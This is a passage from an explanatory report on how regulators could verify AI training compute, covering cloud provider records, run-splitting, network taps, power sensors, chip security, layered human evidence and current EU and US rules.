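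Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting those connections. For example, 128 GPUs could have fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. At 10 megabytes a second, the slow link could carry about 2.5 million tokens of text a second, far more than a chatbot on 128 GPUs would normally need. But sending the gradients of the 102-billion-parameter model over it would take almost six hours for each training step.

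The limit doesn't stop training within a group. At 40% utilization, 128 GPUs could carry out 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, two-thirds as many as the concealed run on 192 GPUs. Researchers are also getting better at training over slow connections, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties for verification.

### Cloud providers as record-keepers

When a developer rents its GPUs, the cloud provider has records that the developer doesn't control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers keep these records for regulators, much as banks do for financial transactions.

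| Record | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes | Often |
| Servers rented, and for how long | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each GPU | Some do | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
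| Code and training data | No | Not applicable |

The provider would confirm who the customer is and who ultimately owns it. It would then multiply the number of GPUs by their maximum speed and the rental time to get an upper limit on the customer's computation. A customer whose total could exceed a legal threshold would have to declare its jobs. The provider would compare the declaration with the power and traffic records and refer any mismatch to the regulator.

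Heim and colleagues rate record-keeping as "highly feasible" because providers already do most of it for billing and maintenance. They consider it feasible to estimate how much computation a customer uses and likely feasible to tell large training runs from inference. But a provider can't check which data a customer used without seeing the customer's code and data.

This arrangement requires the verifier to trust the provider. The main objection is that many leading AI developers own their data centers or have close financial ties to the company that does, so the provider would also benefit from a false report. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this and propose outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licenses for providers, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. These measures could work where the provider is independent of the developer. If one company is both,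 its billing records are also the operator's own records, so independent evidence has to come from the inspections.

### Runs split among several providers

A customer could also divide a run so that no single provider sees all of it. Heim and colleagues compare this to money launderers who split a large payment into small ones. Suppose the law requires a report for any run above 10^25 operations, and the run in the earlier example takes 2.5 × 10^25. If the customer split it evenly among three providers, each would see only about 8.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the reporting threshold.

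The customer could use the providers one after another, renting 8,192 GPUs from each for 30 days. Each provider's total would be below the threshold, but at that rate the customer would pass it in 36 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total.

If the customer instead rented about 2,700 GPUs from all three providers for the full 90 days, neither the total nor the rate would look unusual. But the three groups would have to exchange gradients throughout the run, so each provider should see heavy traffic to the other two.

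Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a run among providers becomes impractical if the threshold is just above the size of current models. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so the customer would need more than ten providers, and few have enough GPUs. This argument is weaker for a run only slightly above the threshold, like the one in the example. There are also many smaller providers now. SemiAnalysis tested 25 companies that rent out GPUs, though some may not have thousands to spare.

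Providers could detect a training run split among them by comparing their records, but they are competitors and might break antitrust law by sharing details about customers. A regulator that received reports from all of them could add up their totals without showing any provider the others' records. The regulator would still need to know which customers with different names had the same owner.

### Sensors outside the chips

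If an operator owns its data center, the verifier could install her own devices there. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds, network taps and power sensors. The verifier has to trust the devices and their makers, but not the operator or the GPUs. The operator also needs to know that the devices aren't spying on it. Both sides would therefore agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample to check that nobody had added anything.

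A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, since nobody can store all of it. The verifier later repeats some of the sampled calculations and checks whether the traffic fits the declared job. A tap between servers misses the NVLink traffic inside them, and one closer to the GPUs would require changing hardware whose design NVIDIA keeps secret. Even with a good sample, nobody has yet found a way to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

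Power sensors help the verifier estimate how much work the GPUs did in total. She then looks for three signs of an undeclared job: declared work that took longer than it should have, higher power use than the declared work needed, or an unexpected pattern in the readings. The estimate is rough because a job can achieve anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's maximum speed, and power draw isn't a precise measure of how many operations the chip performed.

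An operator can also hide a job by overstating its other work. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or add useless calculations to the code it submits and never perform them. If such padding accounted for 10% of the example cluster's computation over 90 days, it could cover 2.5 × 10^24 operations, enough for four of the concealed runs on 192 GPUs. Baker and colleagues propose searching for duplicate jobs and useless calculations, and expect the second search to be harder.

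The main objection to both devices is that they measure chips from the outside, which leaves a margin of error. Baker and colleagues reply that the devices can be added to existing GPUs, and that a margin of error is acceptable when the forbidden activity is large. They aim to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a run on 192 GPUs is too small for their system. They expect the margin of error to matter more as developers need less computation to reach the same capabilities.

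Work published in 2026 includes designs and laboratory data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, gives a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checks. It addresses the first and third of the four questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers the electric current a GPU draws and cites a set of recordings from NVIDIA H200 GPUs in which some training is hidden within declared inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also covers physical signals. No field test in a working cluster, with an operator trying to cheat, appears to have been published.

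### Security built into the chips

A GPU could instead keep records that its owner can't falsify. In the version Baker and colleagues outline, the chip starts only with approved system software. For each job, this software signs a certificate that states the code, the data and the result.

An operator might throw away the certificate for a forbidden job. To prevent this, the chip could count its certificates with a counter that can only go up. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 410, two are missing. Alternatively, each certificate could state how many GPU-hours the job took, and compute accounting would reveal any hours without a certificate.

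Chips could give much more exact evidence than outside sensors, because their software has access to the code and data. That software still has to detect a model's weights when a program disguises them as something else, which is an unsolved problem. The verifier also has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, or find a way to check their work.

The main objection is that secure hardware has a poor track record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. They doubt that current or next-generation chips could withstand a determined government. Some flaws can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

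One proposed solution is for manufacturers to put the security functions in a small, separate part of the chip with a public design. Inspectors could then strip randomly selected chips layer by layer and compare them with that design under a microscope. This is realistic only over a long period, as new chips replace old ones.

Existing features may be good enough for parties that cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organization. More ambitious uses will take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of training as requiring research and development. It also reports that no prototype exists of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run before it can start.

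### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose combining these devices with evidence from people. Their six layers are chip security, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to answer all four questions by itself, so that the others can still answer them if one fails.

| Layer | What could defeat it | What might still reveal the run |
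|---|---|---|
| Chip security | A hidden flaw or a stolen key | Power use or traffic without a matching certificate |
| Network taps | A job that stays inside one server | Power sensors |
| Physical sensors | Exaggerated declarations | Repeating the declared job, or an engineer who helped to falsify it |
| Whistleblower programs | A small, loyal team | Chip counts and sensors |
| Interviews | Employees who lie well | Contradictions with the devices' records |
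| National intelligence | Strict secrecy | Inspections or a whistleblower |

The layers that rely on people work better because AI projects are large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 50 people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten people, it is 18%. An operator therefore has good reason to keep the group small, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs.

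The layers protect each other only if they don't share a weakness. If the same company made the taps and the power sensors, one dishonest supplier could defeat both.

Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, consider whistleblower programs and interviews practical now. Scher and Thiergart say the same of physical chip counts. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that chip security will likely take longest.

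Scher and Thiergart are more specific about the FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can check or restrict its work. They estimated in November 2024 that one version could likely be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. They expected most other mechanisms to need years of research. The gateway design from 2026 suggests that related devices are still at an early stage, but their estimate assumed a serious effort. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s. They also recommend having expert testers attack such devices before they are mass-produced, which would add time.

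### Inspecting records that the operator wants to keep secret

To check an operator's records thoroughly, a verifier may need its weights, training data and code, which a competitor or a rival government would like to steal. Shavit's answer was a neutral cluster. Baker and colleagues explain how two parties that distrust each other could share one:

1. The verifier supplies the computers and guards them, so that the operator can't interfere with the tests.
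2. The operator controls the area around them. It searches people as they leave, and can shield the room against radio signals.
3. The operator brings in its records, and the computers run tests that both sides have agreed on.
4. Only a short answer leaves the room, such as "pass" or "fail".

Such an answer contains one bit of information. Ten thousand answers would fill 1,250 bytes, so nobody could steal a 204-gigabyte model this way. A dishonest verifier could still use a few answers to learn one valuable detail, such as an unusual training setting. The operator can guard against this by examining the tests beforehand, but seeing the tests also makes it easier for the operator to prepare records that will pass. Baker and colleagues suggest making some details of the tests public and keeping others secret.

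Fixed tests also can't follow up on a surprising result. A human inspector can, but she will remember what she has seen. An AI system could investigate and then have its memory erased, if both sides considered it reliable enough.

The verifier may also be unable to trust the GPUs in the neutral cluster. She may need the same type of GPU as the operator to repeat the operator's work, and a chip from a supplier she distrusts could contain a hidden function that falsifies the result. She could have the code converted to run on a different chip and compare the results, allowing for rounding differences. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and include it among the projects they would start early.

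### What current rules let outsiders check

Existing laws require much less than these proposals. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. The Act's voluntary code of practice includes a form where developers report these figures and explain how they measured or estimated the computation.

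The Commission can request additional information and conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access to source code if necessary. It could presumably ask for cluster logs, but neither the Act nor the code of practice specifically requires developers to keep them. The Act's logging rules for high-risk AI systems cover how a system operates, not the cluster that trained it.

A different EU rule does require measurements. Heim and colleagues note that data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report figures such as their energy use and data traffic. At 5.6 kilowatts per server, the example cluster would draw 5.7 megawatts, so it would have to report. But running the 24 spare servers for 90 days would add less than 0.6% to its annual energy use, so the figures would help little in finding the concealed run.

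The United States briefly had a rule closer to Heim and colleagues' proposal. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies to report computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, about 12 times the capacity of the example cluster. It also called for cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

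State laws focus on safety documents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report such risks, which is a limited form of the whistleblower layer. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publishing and reporting duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law requires developers to give outsiders their cluster logs.

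Six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could ask for scheduler logs or power readings, but the company could refuse because the accord has no legal force.
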